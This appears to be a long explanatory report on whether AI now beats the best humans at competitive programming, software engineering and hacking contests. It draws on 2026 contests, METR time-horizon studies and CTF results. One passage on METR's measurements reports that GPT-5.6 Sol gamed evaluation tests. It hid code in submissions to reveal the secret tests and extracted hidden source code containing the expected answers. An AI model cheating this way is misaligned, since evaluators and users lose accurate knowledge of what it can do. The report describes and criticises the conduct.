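The July 2026 World Tour Finals had the strongest human field of the five contests. AtCoder announced that an OpenAI system would play an exhibition match against the finalists in both divisions.

The heuristic division was held first and lasted two days, with submissions closed from 10 pm to 8 am. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system won easily, even though the organisers chose a problem designed to favour humans. Psyho, who had beaten OpenAI's model the year before, said it had "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. Leads in heuristic contests are hard to interpret, because a 10% higher score may be trivial on one problem and nearly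 impossible on another. Even a rough estimate of extra working days from one expert is probably more informative.

The algorithm division was held the next day. Competitors had seven hours to solve five problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved problems A, B and C quickly, about as fast as in its practice runs on earlier contests, which it usually finished in under an hour. Two hours in, it had failed several times to solve D and E, while no human had solved more than one problem. It solved D after about three hours and E later. It finished with 8,300 points, and the best human had 4,300.

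Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said during the livestream that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. Yet at least one of the 12 human finalists solved D, which held the AI up for three hours. None of them solved C or E, one of which the AI solved quickly. The AI is better overall, but it and the humans had difficulty with different problems.

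That difference could matter in other contests. If organisers knew which problems AI finds unusually hard, they could set five like D, and the result might be closer. But the organisers of the heuristic contest tried to help the humans and failed, and OpenAI's system did eventually solve D. Minaiev also said that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier, so if organisers design a contest around the system's current weaknesses, those weaknesses may be gone by the final.

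The result is hard to attribute to OpenAI's sponsorship of the event, though the concern is reasonable. Tests determine whether a program is correct, the organisers leaned towards the humans when choosing the heuristic problem, and OpenAI had also sponsored the 2025 final, which it lost. The event's exhibition status doesn't weaken the comparison much either, because the finalists had a strong incentive to try. The human winner of the heuristic final stood to receive 1,000,000 yen, plus another 600,000 for also beating the AI.

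A more serious problem is that we don't know how much computation the system used. Minaiev described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, with a small scaffold that lets it use more computation during the contest. The system had no internet access. The Decoder doesn't report how many copies of the model ran at once or what they cost, so the win could have cost about as much as Sakana AI's or a thousand times more. If it was very expensive, a team would be a fairer opponent.

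The results give some idea of how a team might have done. Between them, the 12 finalists solved three of the five problems, and OpenAI's system solved all five. A team could have done better than three, because its members could have shared ideas and concentrated on C and E, which no finalist solved alone in seven hours. To match OpenAI's system, the team would have had to solve both.

Only six problems separated the AI from the humans across the two divisions. That is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain two announced wins by such margins.

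### Nvidia's run at the 2026 olympiad

The IOI took place in Tashkent in August 2026, with nearly 400 contestants from over 90 countries and regions. Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points out of 600, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). A system from Nvidia scored 535.4 on the same problems while the contest was under way.

Unlike OpenAI, Nvidia published a detailed account of its method, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and from online practice sites, and packaged each with its tests and known solutions so that a computer could mark new attempts. They then trained Nvidia's own general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning on these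 problems.

To choose a teacher for the Nvidia model, the researchers tested two Chinese models on the 2025 IOI problems. They chose GLM-5.2, which earned 66.0% of the points with a single program per problem, compared with 55.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and wrote shorter answers. Training on GLM-5.2's reasoning raised the Nvidia model's single-program score from 45.5% to 59.4%, still below its teacher's.

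A score of 59.4% is about 356 points, and a gold medal in 2025 took 438.3. The rest of the improvement came from a procedure called GenCorrect, which works through each problem in five rounds:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs for the problem, and the system discards those that don't compile.
2. The system groups the remaining programs by similarity and picks ten that differ as much as possible, so that it doesn't waste submissions on ten versions of one idea.
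3. It submits these ten and receives a score for every subtask.
4. It shows the model the best score so far on each subtask, along with a few of the most useful earlier programs. The model then picks an unsolved subtask and tries again.

Five rounds of ten submissions use up the limit of 50. The system keeps track of its progress with a simple rule. If s_t(c) is the score of program c on subtask t, and S_r is the set of programs submitted in round r, then the best score on that subtask after round r is

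A_r(t) = max(A_{r−1}(t), max_{c ∈ S_r} s_t(c)), with A_0(t) = 0

The IOI scores contestants the same way, so the model can focus on a subtask it hasn't solved without losing points it already has. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of the system averaged 343.9 points after the first round and 502.0 after the fifth.

For the live run, the researchers also raised the number of programs in the last round from 200 to 1,000 and compressed the model so that it produced text 3.7 times as fast. The compression lowered its single-program score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%, but they evidently expected many attempts by a slightly worse model to beat fewer attempts by a better one. To choose ten of the 1,000 programs, the model wrote test-input generators and a scoring script. The system ran every program on 100 of the generated inputs, and the script ranked the programs.

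The system could write 1,800 programs for each problem, or 10,800 for the whole contest. If they were as long as its average answer to the 2025 problems, they would total about 900 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The system used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at once. Running all of them for both five-hour sessions would take 7,600 chip-hours and cost $38,000 at an assumed rental price of $5 per chip-hour.

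Xu could not write 1,800 programs for one problem. Ficek and colleagues accept this and describe the result as a comparison of systems with the same time and submission limits but unequal resources. The submission limit still makes the comparison much fairer, because the system itself had to choose which 50 of its 1,800 programs to submit and could not learn the official scores of the rest.

Specialised training seems a weaker objection, because human contestants also practise on old problems and the system attempted the 2026 problems before their public release. But the researchers tuned the whole system for this one contest, which limits what the result shows about Nvidia's model in general.

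The IOI also did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings, although the system used the same submission platform as the human contestants and followed their rules on time, submissions and internet access. We therefore have only Nvidia's word that nobody helped. Nvidia plans to release the model and the software that ran it, which would let others check how well the system does on these problems. That couldn't prove what happened during the contest, but it would make an undisclosed trick less likely.

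Nvidia has already done a partial check by running the standard version of GenCorrect five times on the same problems after the contest. It averaged 521.72 points, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The average is above Xu's score, but the lowest run is three points below it, so the system would usually have beaten the best student in the contest and would sometimes have come second.

It isn't clear that the system would beat the top human every year. An earlier version scored 502.0 points on the 2025 problems, which was apparently not enough to beat that year's winner, since the researchers describe the 2026 result as the first time an AI has outscored the top human on any IOI problem set. The same earlier version averaged 9.6 problems out of 12 on the 2025 ICPC finals, about level with the fourth-placed team and well short of St Petersburg's 11. It improved little after the second round.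 The researchers suggest this is because ICPC entrants learn only whether a program passed, while at the IOI the model can use subtask scores to work out which part of the problem is left to solve.

Another system did much worse on the IOI 2026 problems. *Beyond the Verdict* reports 390.20 points for programs that a model had revised over several rounds of feedback. That is above the gold-medal threshold of 361.12 but more than 100 points behind Xu. The system got full marks on two problems and about 35 points on each of two others. Several AI systems can now score high enough for a gold medal, but only an exceptional one can still beat the winner.

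### What does one answer get you?

These systems differ greatly from a chatbot that answers a programming question once. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, Alarifi and Alam (2026) gave GPT-5.5 three older IOI problems, allowing one program per attempt, no feedback and medium reasoning effort. They ran it 81 times on each problem, across nine prompt styles. Its average scores were about 67, 31 and 25 out of 100. It beat the average contestant on one problem, fell short on the other two, and scored below the average gold medallist on all three.

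The researchers chose problems that give fine-grained partial credit, and three problems can't represent a whole field. The human scores also came from five-hour sessions with up to 50 submissions. Still, GPT-5.5 is only slightly older than the model that won at AtCoder, so extra computation and repeated attempts probably explain much of the gap between the two results.

AI also looked weak at hard problems in 2025 partly because some benchmarks allowed only one answer. Olympiad medallists helped to analyse LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest problems published that June, and found that the leading models solved none of the hardest group, which human experts can solve. Less than three months later, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC finals. Some of the improvement came from newer models, but the ICPC system could also run its code and submit more than once.

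Models have since become much better at single answers too. In tests by Ficek and colleagues, two models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solved 83.8% and 78.2% of the LiveCodeBench Pro problems with one program each. These overall scores don't show how many of the hardest problems remain unsolved, and most of the 16% that GLM-5.2 missed could be in that group. The AtCoder final is more informative about the hardest problems. An AI solved its problems D and E, which were unusually hard even for a contest between the world's best.

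### Which bar has AI reached?

AI has clearly passed the best individual competitors. An OpenAI system beat twelve of the world's best algorithm specialists, scoring nearly twice as many points as any of them, and the heuristic specialists lost just as badly on a problem meant to suit them. AI is superhuman at competitive programming in the strict sense when the contest lasts between several hours and two days, the problems are marked automatically, and the developer can use as much computation as it wants.

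The evidence that AI can beat teams is good but less complete. OpenAI's system beat every student team at the 2025 ICPC finals and solved more of the problems than all the teams put together. A contest between an AI and a team of AtCoder finalists would best answer the complaint about parallel attempts, but nobody has arranged one yet.

It is also unclear how cheaply AI can beat the best programmers. Sakana AI's win cost $1,300 but came against an open field, and what OpenAI spent to beat the finalists is unknown. Almost any company could pay $1,000 for that level of performance on a difficult algorithm, but very few would pay $1 million.

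The next ICPC finals could help with some of this. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave their dates as 15–20 November 2026, but ICPC now lists them for 4–9 April 2027, so there is no 2026 result. Another perfect score by an AI would add only a little to what the 2025 finals established. An AI entry with a published computing budget that a university team could afford would be much more informative.

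## Do contest wins show that AI is better than the best software engineers?

No. Contest wins show that AI is better than the best people at one part of a software engineer's job, which is writing short programs for problems that somebody else has stated exactly.

Suppose a hospital wants software that prevents double bookings of its operating theatres. The engineer must find out what counts as a double booking, and two departments may disagree about whether an emergency can displace a routine operation. The new code has to fit into several hundred thousand lines of old code, some of it written by people who have since left. Colleagues review each change and may ask for a simpler version. The work takes weeks, and years later somebody else will have to modify the code.

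An AtCoder finalist faces none of this, so better evidence about engineering has to come from tests on longer and messier work. Many now exist, but most compare AI with ordinary professionals, not with the best.

### What would a superhuman coder have to do?

AI 2027 defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, while being much faster and cheaper. The definition requires that the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks on average 30 times as fast as the best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers could therefore run 6,000 agents, which would do as much coding as 180,000 copies of its best engineer.

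The definition of a "superhuman coder" requires much more than being better than the best engineer. A system that did slightly better work than that engineer at the same speed and cost would be superhuman in the strict sense but would not meet the definition. The definition is also narrower in scope, because it covers only the coding involved in AI research.

The forecast starts from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks that people attempted for up to eight hours. It then lists what a system that had mastered those tasks might still be unable to do. Each milestone includes the ones before it:

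| Gap | What the AI would have to do |
|---|---|
| Length | Complete month-long projects 80% of the time at human cost and speed, changing up to 10,000 lines of code, with clear instructions and tests |
| Complexity | Change more than 20,000 lines in codebases of around 500,000 |
| Feedback | Do this from a vague description, without tests |
| Parallel projects | Work across several codebases that depend on each other |
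| Specialisation | Work on the actual projects of a leading AI company |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast |

A claim to have built a superhuman coder would need measurements for every row. Most existing evidence is about the first. Contests help least with the third row, because they always supply an exact problem and a judge. Professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch expected that gap to take the longest to cross, about 18 months at the 2024 rate of progress. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, expected about six months.

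### Does code that passes the tests get accepted?

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of AI on real software, contains 500 problems that people reported in open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code from before anyone fixed the problem, and must change the code to fix it. Its change is then tested in two ways. The first group of tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the model has solved the problem. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the model has broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

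This is closer to an engineer's work than a contest is, because the code already exists and the reports are sometimes vague. By the end of 2025 the best models passed about 80% of the tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February 2026, because many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests and because models had seen some of the solutions in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has harder tasks that require longer changes across several files. Those changes are still graded by automatic tests.

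Tests don't check whether the next person can understand the code, or whether it duplicates something the project already has. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, care a lot about both. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, citing code quality and violations of the project's conventions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an algorithm.

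Half is a lot, but maintainers also send back many changes written by people, so the result doesn't mean AI is half as good as a human contributor. The fairest comparison would have the same maintainers review an AI's change and an expert's change for the same problem, without knowing which was which. The models in the study are also at least eight months old.

Users still complain about newer models. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) describes complaints made within a week of Claude Opus 5's release in July 2026. Users said that it rewrote large sections of a codebase to fix a small bug, and that it created more review work than it saved. These complaints don't show how often this happened, but a contest would never reveal the problem, because the judge only runs the program and doesn't measure how much of it changed.

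### How long a task can AI complete?

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon that METR uses. The method has five steps:

1. Researchers collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score.
2. They pay skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has succeeded or tried, a researcher estimates the length.
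3. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.
4. The researchers fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. They find the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, if h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is only about 71 minutes. Those values are close to the ones for Claude Opus 4.6. It could do half of the tasks that take a person a day and a half of work, but to get four successes in five, a user had to keep to tasks of about an hour.

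If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, its chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be well above or below 50%. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the test tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The people who set the times are competent, but they aren't the best in the world. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They also start without knowing the code, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who had worked on the project for years might finish much sooner. A 12-hour horizon therefore can't show that an AI is better than the best engineers.

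METR's time horizon can't show that an AI is worse than human engineers, either. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, the human testers sometimes gave up, submitted wrong answers, or ran out of time after eight hours. The standard calculation uses only the times from successful human attempts, so it compares a model that succeeds 50% of the time with people who succeeded every time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that accounting for the failed human attempts raises the AI horizons by 28–47%.

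The 50% horizon has grown very fast. It was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from that November, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, less than three months later. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought this much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

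### Why did the measurements run out of range?

Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30, so there are too few long tasks to show the limits of the best models. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. One of its estimates had a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, or about one to seven eight-hour working days.

With so few long tasks, small statistical choices can change the estimates a lot. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours until March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting and lowered it to 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, which a model might have seen in training, would reduce it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

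When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, including some that Opus 4.6 had failed, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so occasional failures on very easy tasks make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon even though the model's results had improved.

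The human times are uncertain too. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. So we can be fairly confident that AI is improving rapidly and steadily at longer tasks, but much less confident about any one model's horizon.

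Even a steady rate is hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises with length again. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

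Some models also cheat. METR (2026) began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one case the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. An engineer who did this at work would deliver code that passed the tests but didn't do what the customer wanted.

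Even if all these problems were solved, the forecasters at AI 2027 would still disagree about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Nikola Jurkovic's central estimate was six weeks, while Lifland's was ten years of human work on tasks like METR's, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland's estimate is this long partly because tidy tasks are easier than real ones, so AI might need to do very long tidy tasks before it could manage six months of ordinary engineering.

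### Replacing the old tasks

In the MirrorCode benchmark, AI must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The benchmark avoids the shortage of long tasks by using existing software, which varies widely in size. Epoch AI's examples range from simple utilities to Apple's programming language Pkl, which has roughly 100,000 lines of code. The AI gets the program's documentation and a working copy it can run, so when it is unsure what the program should do, it can try an input and look at the output.

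Before the benchmark's release, the hardest program that AI had definitely rebuilt was a converter for the CommonMark text format. The original converter is about 16,000 lines long. The best systems had not finished the hardest programs, even with up to about a billion tokens, though Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, guessed that they would succeed with more tokens. He had expected the benchmark to be very hard for AI, but AI had saturated many of the early tasks before the release.

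This is good evidence against one objection to contest results, that AI can only write short programs. A system that rebuilds 16,000 lines of working code has kept a large design consistent for a long time. But the task has no unclear requirements. The system can check the working copy to find out exactly what the program should do, while very few customers can answer every question about what they want.

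Adamczewski also describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini had AI write a C compiler, the program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. Adamczewski's impression is that Carlini stopped when progress seemed to stall and attempts to make the compiler more efficient were introducing bugs, though the budget of about $20,000 may also have run out. If that impression is right, the AI had run into an ordinary maintenance problem, which is that a larger program has more parts that can break.

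*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest measurements, published in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. AI continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a computer can check. In one open-ended task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's employees judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

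These are hardly coding tasks, but senior engineers also have to decide what is worth building and judge whether an argument holds up. Models are improving at this too. On test design, newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year ago were clearly below it. Presumably a design can clear that bar and still not be one a researcher would use. It would help to know how many designs by human experts METR's employees would find useful, since most people's ideas for new tests are probably not very good either.

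### Does AI make engineers faster?

Another approach is to compare how engineers do their own work with and without AI. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on large projects they already knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

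The result surprised many people, partly because models were already doing well on benchmarks. The trial's result and METR's time-horizon results can both be correct, because the time-horizon tasks compare AI with people who have never seen the code, while the developers in the trial knew their projects intimately and had high standards for what went into them. The trial is also a good reason not to rely on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

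That earlier finding is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which more recent models materially sped developers up, but calls the method unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or left out some tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk doing it without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to 20 minutes each, saving 33% of the time overall. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up from the trial, the saving on the remaining six is only 11%. The trial would then underestimate the benefit by a factor of three, even though the researchers had randomised every task they were given.

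Developers can now set several agents to work on different tasks at once, which also makes their speed harder to measure. If three tasks take an hour each but all happen in the same hour, timing them separately makes the developer look three times slower than they were.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tries to fix both problems. Everyone works on the same task, speeding up a program that trains a model, so nobody can withhold the tasks where AI helps most. The study counts only the hours each person actively works, and it randomly assigns each participant one of two models. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

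That is a large improvement between two models released in the same year, but the pilot used only one task, which had a clear score, and it had no group without AI. Even a perfect trial of this kind would compare a person using AI with another person using AI, or with a person working alone. An engineer could become five times faster because AI does all the routine work, and still be better than the AI at the difficult part.

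### What can we learn from AI at work?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. These labs employ some of the best engineers in the world, who could write the code themselves, so this is evidence that AI's code is good enough to be worth using. But a lab may reasonably prefer acceptable code in ten minutes to excellent code in two days, so its engineers might still write something better given more time. The share of lines written by AI also doesn't show who decided what to build or how many drafts engineers threw away.

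Measurements of research speed are more informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. According to Newsroom America, it concluded that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress there. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. A doubling would be a very big change, but it would fall far short of how much AI 2027's superhuman coders would increase a company's coding output.

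Other company data point to a large gap between benchmarks and daily work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original task suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons in OpenAI's and Google's internal data with the horizons METR's benchmark would imply for the same models. The benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

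Those ratios probably exaggerate the difference in what the AI can do. The benchmark figures are extrapolated from the models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities, in a range where the horizon is hard to measure. The human times may not be comparable either. Employees who know their company's code well finish sooner than METR's testers would, so the same work counts as a shorter task. Still, only very large errors could explain a factor of 33, and OpenAI itself reported a difference in the same direction.

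Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI's performance shows a large and growing gap between verifiable tasks, where success can be checked, and open-ended ones. A plausible reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A computer can grade a million attempts at a programming problem in the time a senior engineer needs to review a few designs. Programming contests are among the most verifiable tasks, so we should expect AI to surpass the best humans there first.

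The test-design results suggest that AI is improving at open-ended work too, which is the strongest evidence against a permanent divide. Much of engineering can also be made verifiable. If an engineer writes thorough tests, an AI can do the rest under conditions more like MirrorCode's, leaving the engineer to decide what the tests should be. The best engineers still seem to be ahead at that, though nobody has measured by how much. To find out, someone would have to give an AI and several outstanding engineers the same vague request and the same large codebase, let them work for a month, and have maintainers judge the results without knowing who wrote them. The maintainers would then need to keep using the code for a year, because some of the worst mistakes only show up when somebody tries to change it.

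## Has AI beaten the best hackers in competitions and simulated attacks?

Nobody has yet reported an AI, working alone, beating the best human hacking teams. AI agents do beat most human competitors in hacking contests, and the best models can carry out long attacks on simulated networks that nobody is defending. Comparing AI with the best teams is getting harder because those teams now use AI themselves.

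### Puzzles and live battles

CTF contests come in two main formats. In the puzzle format, which hackers call Jeopardy after the American quiz show, the organisers publish a set of separate challenges. One challenge might be to break a weak code, and another to work out what an unfamiliar program does. Each solved challenge yields a flag, which earns points. The teams can't interfere with each other.

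In the attack-defence format, every team runs its own copy of the same flawed programs and tries to steal flags from the other teams' copies while repairing its own. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025) explains that the organisers regularly check which stolen flags each team has handed in, then replace the flags with new ones. Teams earn points for stealing flags, protecting their own, and keeping their programs running, so a team can't protect itself by switching everything off.

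The best-known contest takes place at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. The contest's qualifying round consists of puzzles, and its final is mainly attack-defence. Twelve teams reached the 2025 final.

This final is probably the hardest test against humans that an AI could face. Only the strongest teams get through the qualifier, and several good teams often merge to enter as one. Opponents also fix their flaws during the contest, so an attack that works in the morning may fail by the afternoon.

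The AtCoder finals in programming rank individuals, but the top hacking contest, at DEF CON, ranks large teams of specialists. Winning it would therefore prove more than the claim requires, and an AI could lose to all twelve teams and still be better than any individual hacker.

### AI's record in puzzle contests

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, organised two puzzle contests in 2025 in which AI agents competed against thousands of people. According to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, the agents did much better than expected and beat most of the people.

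Anthropic's model Claude entered one of the two, which the training company Hack The Box hosted in March. Anthropic reports that Claude solved 19 of the 20 challenges but came 30th of 161 teams, and fourth of the eight AI teams. The contest was too easy to show which team was best, since a team could miss only one challenge and still finish 30th.

Claude did much worse on harder puzzles. At PlaidCTF in early April it tried many times and solved nothing, and it failed again at the DEF CON qualifier a week later. An AI's rank in one hacking contest therefore predicts its rank in another poorly, unless the challenges are about equally difficult.

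AI was far better at these puzzles a year later. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (April 2026) describes an agent that won one of the easier contests by running several models at once. A small model quickly dealt with the easiest challenges, a larger one worked slowly on the hard ones, and a coordinating model passed useful discoveries to stuck agents. When teams tie on points, the faster one wins, so a team that can pay for more computation has an advantage. At the hardest contests, including DEF CON, AI still could not solve most challenges alone.

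OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed better still. *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (Debono, 2026) argues that GPT-5.5 is better than the average player and can solve a medium-hard challenge from a single request. OtterSec, the security firm that published the post, is spending $100,000 on contest formats in which human decisions would still matter. It thinks a puzzle leaderboard increasingly measures how many tokens a team can afford.

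Debono sketches the effect as a curve of results against skill. Before AI, results rose steadily with skill. With AI, even weak players get good results, and more skill adds almost nothing until the very top, where results climb steeply because only the most talented people can solve the challenges that AI can't. The sketch is an expert's impression, not a measurement. If it is right, the best hackers were still ahead of AI in mid-2026, though Debono doubts that organisers can keep writing challenges that new models can't solve.

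### How much does AI help the best teams?

At Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest in November 2025, AI-assisted teams and human-only teams attempted the same 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams across the whole field, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times as fast as the best human-only teams. However, the best AI-assisted team solved 32 challenges, while a human-only team solved all 36.

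Those four challenges suggest that in late 2025 the strongest people could still do things that teams with AI could not. But the result depends partly on how many teams each side had, because the best of a thousand teams will usually beat the best of fifty similar ones. The AI-assisted teams also included people, so the models may not be the only reason they missed those four. AI has also improved a lot since then.

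In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered AI agents, compared with 16 of the next 75. This doesn't show that the agents put those teams at the top, because good teams may adopt new tools sooner.

The agents' accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags, but they made up 2.7% of all accounts, and half of them were never active. The 4.2% is probably too low an estimate of AI's contribution, since people could also ask a model for help and submit the answer from their own accounts.

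Fifteen teams solved every challenge in Hack The Box's 2026 contest, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. The median solution came 13.8 hours into the contest, compared with 26 hours in 2024. The challenges and the teams changed each year, so nobody can tell how much of this was due to AI. But the contest is now too easy to separate the best teams by score. An autonomous AI that solved everything would only tie with those fifteen teams, unless the organisers ranked them by speed.

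### Autonomous AI against strong teams

The clearest test of an autonomous AI against strong hackers took place in Seoul in July 2026, at the final of the Codegate contest. More than 3,300 people took part that year. Kim (2026), in *KAIST AI Hacker in Seventh Place*, reports that 21 teams competed for 24 hours in the open division. One team was an AI from the Korean university KAIST. It analysed the challenges, planned its strategy and searched for flaws without human help.

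An AI finished 18th in its first hacking contest, according to *AI Hacker Places 18th in Its First Hacking Contest* (Yoo, 2026). It was also 18th after an hour, but had climbed to seventh by the fourth hour and at one point ranked even higher.

The AI may have solved the easier challenges quickly and then run out of ones it could do. Codegate reduces the value of a challenge as more teams solve it, so the AI's early points would have shrunk as human teams solved the same challenges. The early rankings were also unreliable, because many teams were holding back answers to check them first. Half an hour into the contest, Blue Water, the multinational team that had won the previous two years, was 17th.

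The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) names the Japanese team BunkyoWesterns as the winner. Yoo reports that skill in combining several AI models decided who won. The KAIST system therefore lost to people using AI, and we don't know how it would have done against people working without AI. It also may not have been the best AI available, and a leading lab with a larger computing budget might have done much better, as OpenAI did when it entered the hardest programming finals.

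AI has been mediocre at defence. In a 2025 regional contest for American students, teams protected computer systems against human attackers for 16 hours over two days, and Claude came sixth of nine. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes a similar contest a year later, in which Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 agents that ran with little help from its employees. They came seventh of 11, competing against ten teams of eight students each.

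In the later contest, two members of the attacking side attacked the AI team, using closely supervised AI agents, while the others attacked the students. This could have made the AI team's task harder or easier than the students'. Still, six student teams finished ahead of it, and students are usually not the best defenders in the world. Unless the two attackers were unusually good, AI was well short of superhuman at this kind of defence in early 2026.

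### What happened at DEF CON in 2026?

The DEF CON qualifier in May 2026 allowed teams to use AI as long as people led the work, according to CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026). CloudLabs belongs to a combined Brazilian team that came 28th of 686. If this account is right, an AI working alone could not have qualified in the ordinary way, however good it was.

The Brazilian team's experience gives some idea of what people still contributed. In one challenge, the team had to reconstruct internet traffic from photographs of paper strips. Many members typed out the contents by hand, and one of them found a clever way to recover a missing piece. The method needed an exact timestamp, which an AI agent worked out at another member's request.

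On a different challenge, the team misjudged what kind of information a radio signal contained. Its agents searched the possibilities systematically but produced nothing useful. Another team solved the challenge by reading the signal in a much simpler way. These are only two examples, but in both the most important step was to see the problem differently, and a person took that step in the challenge the first team solved.

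Blue Water won the final in August. Georgia Tech reports that the team scored 578,103 points, 27% more than 0x4b52, which came second with 454,797. Blue Water combined members of six established teams, including BunkyoWesterns, the Codegate winners. Official play lasted about 16½ hours over three days, and teams could keep working overnight.

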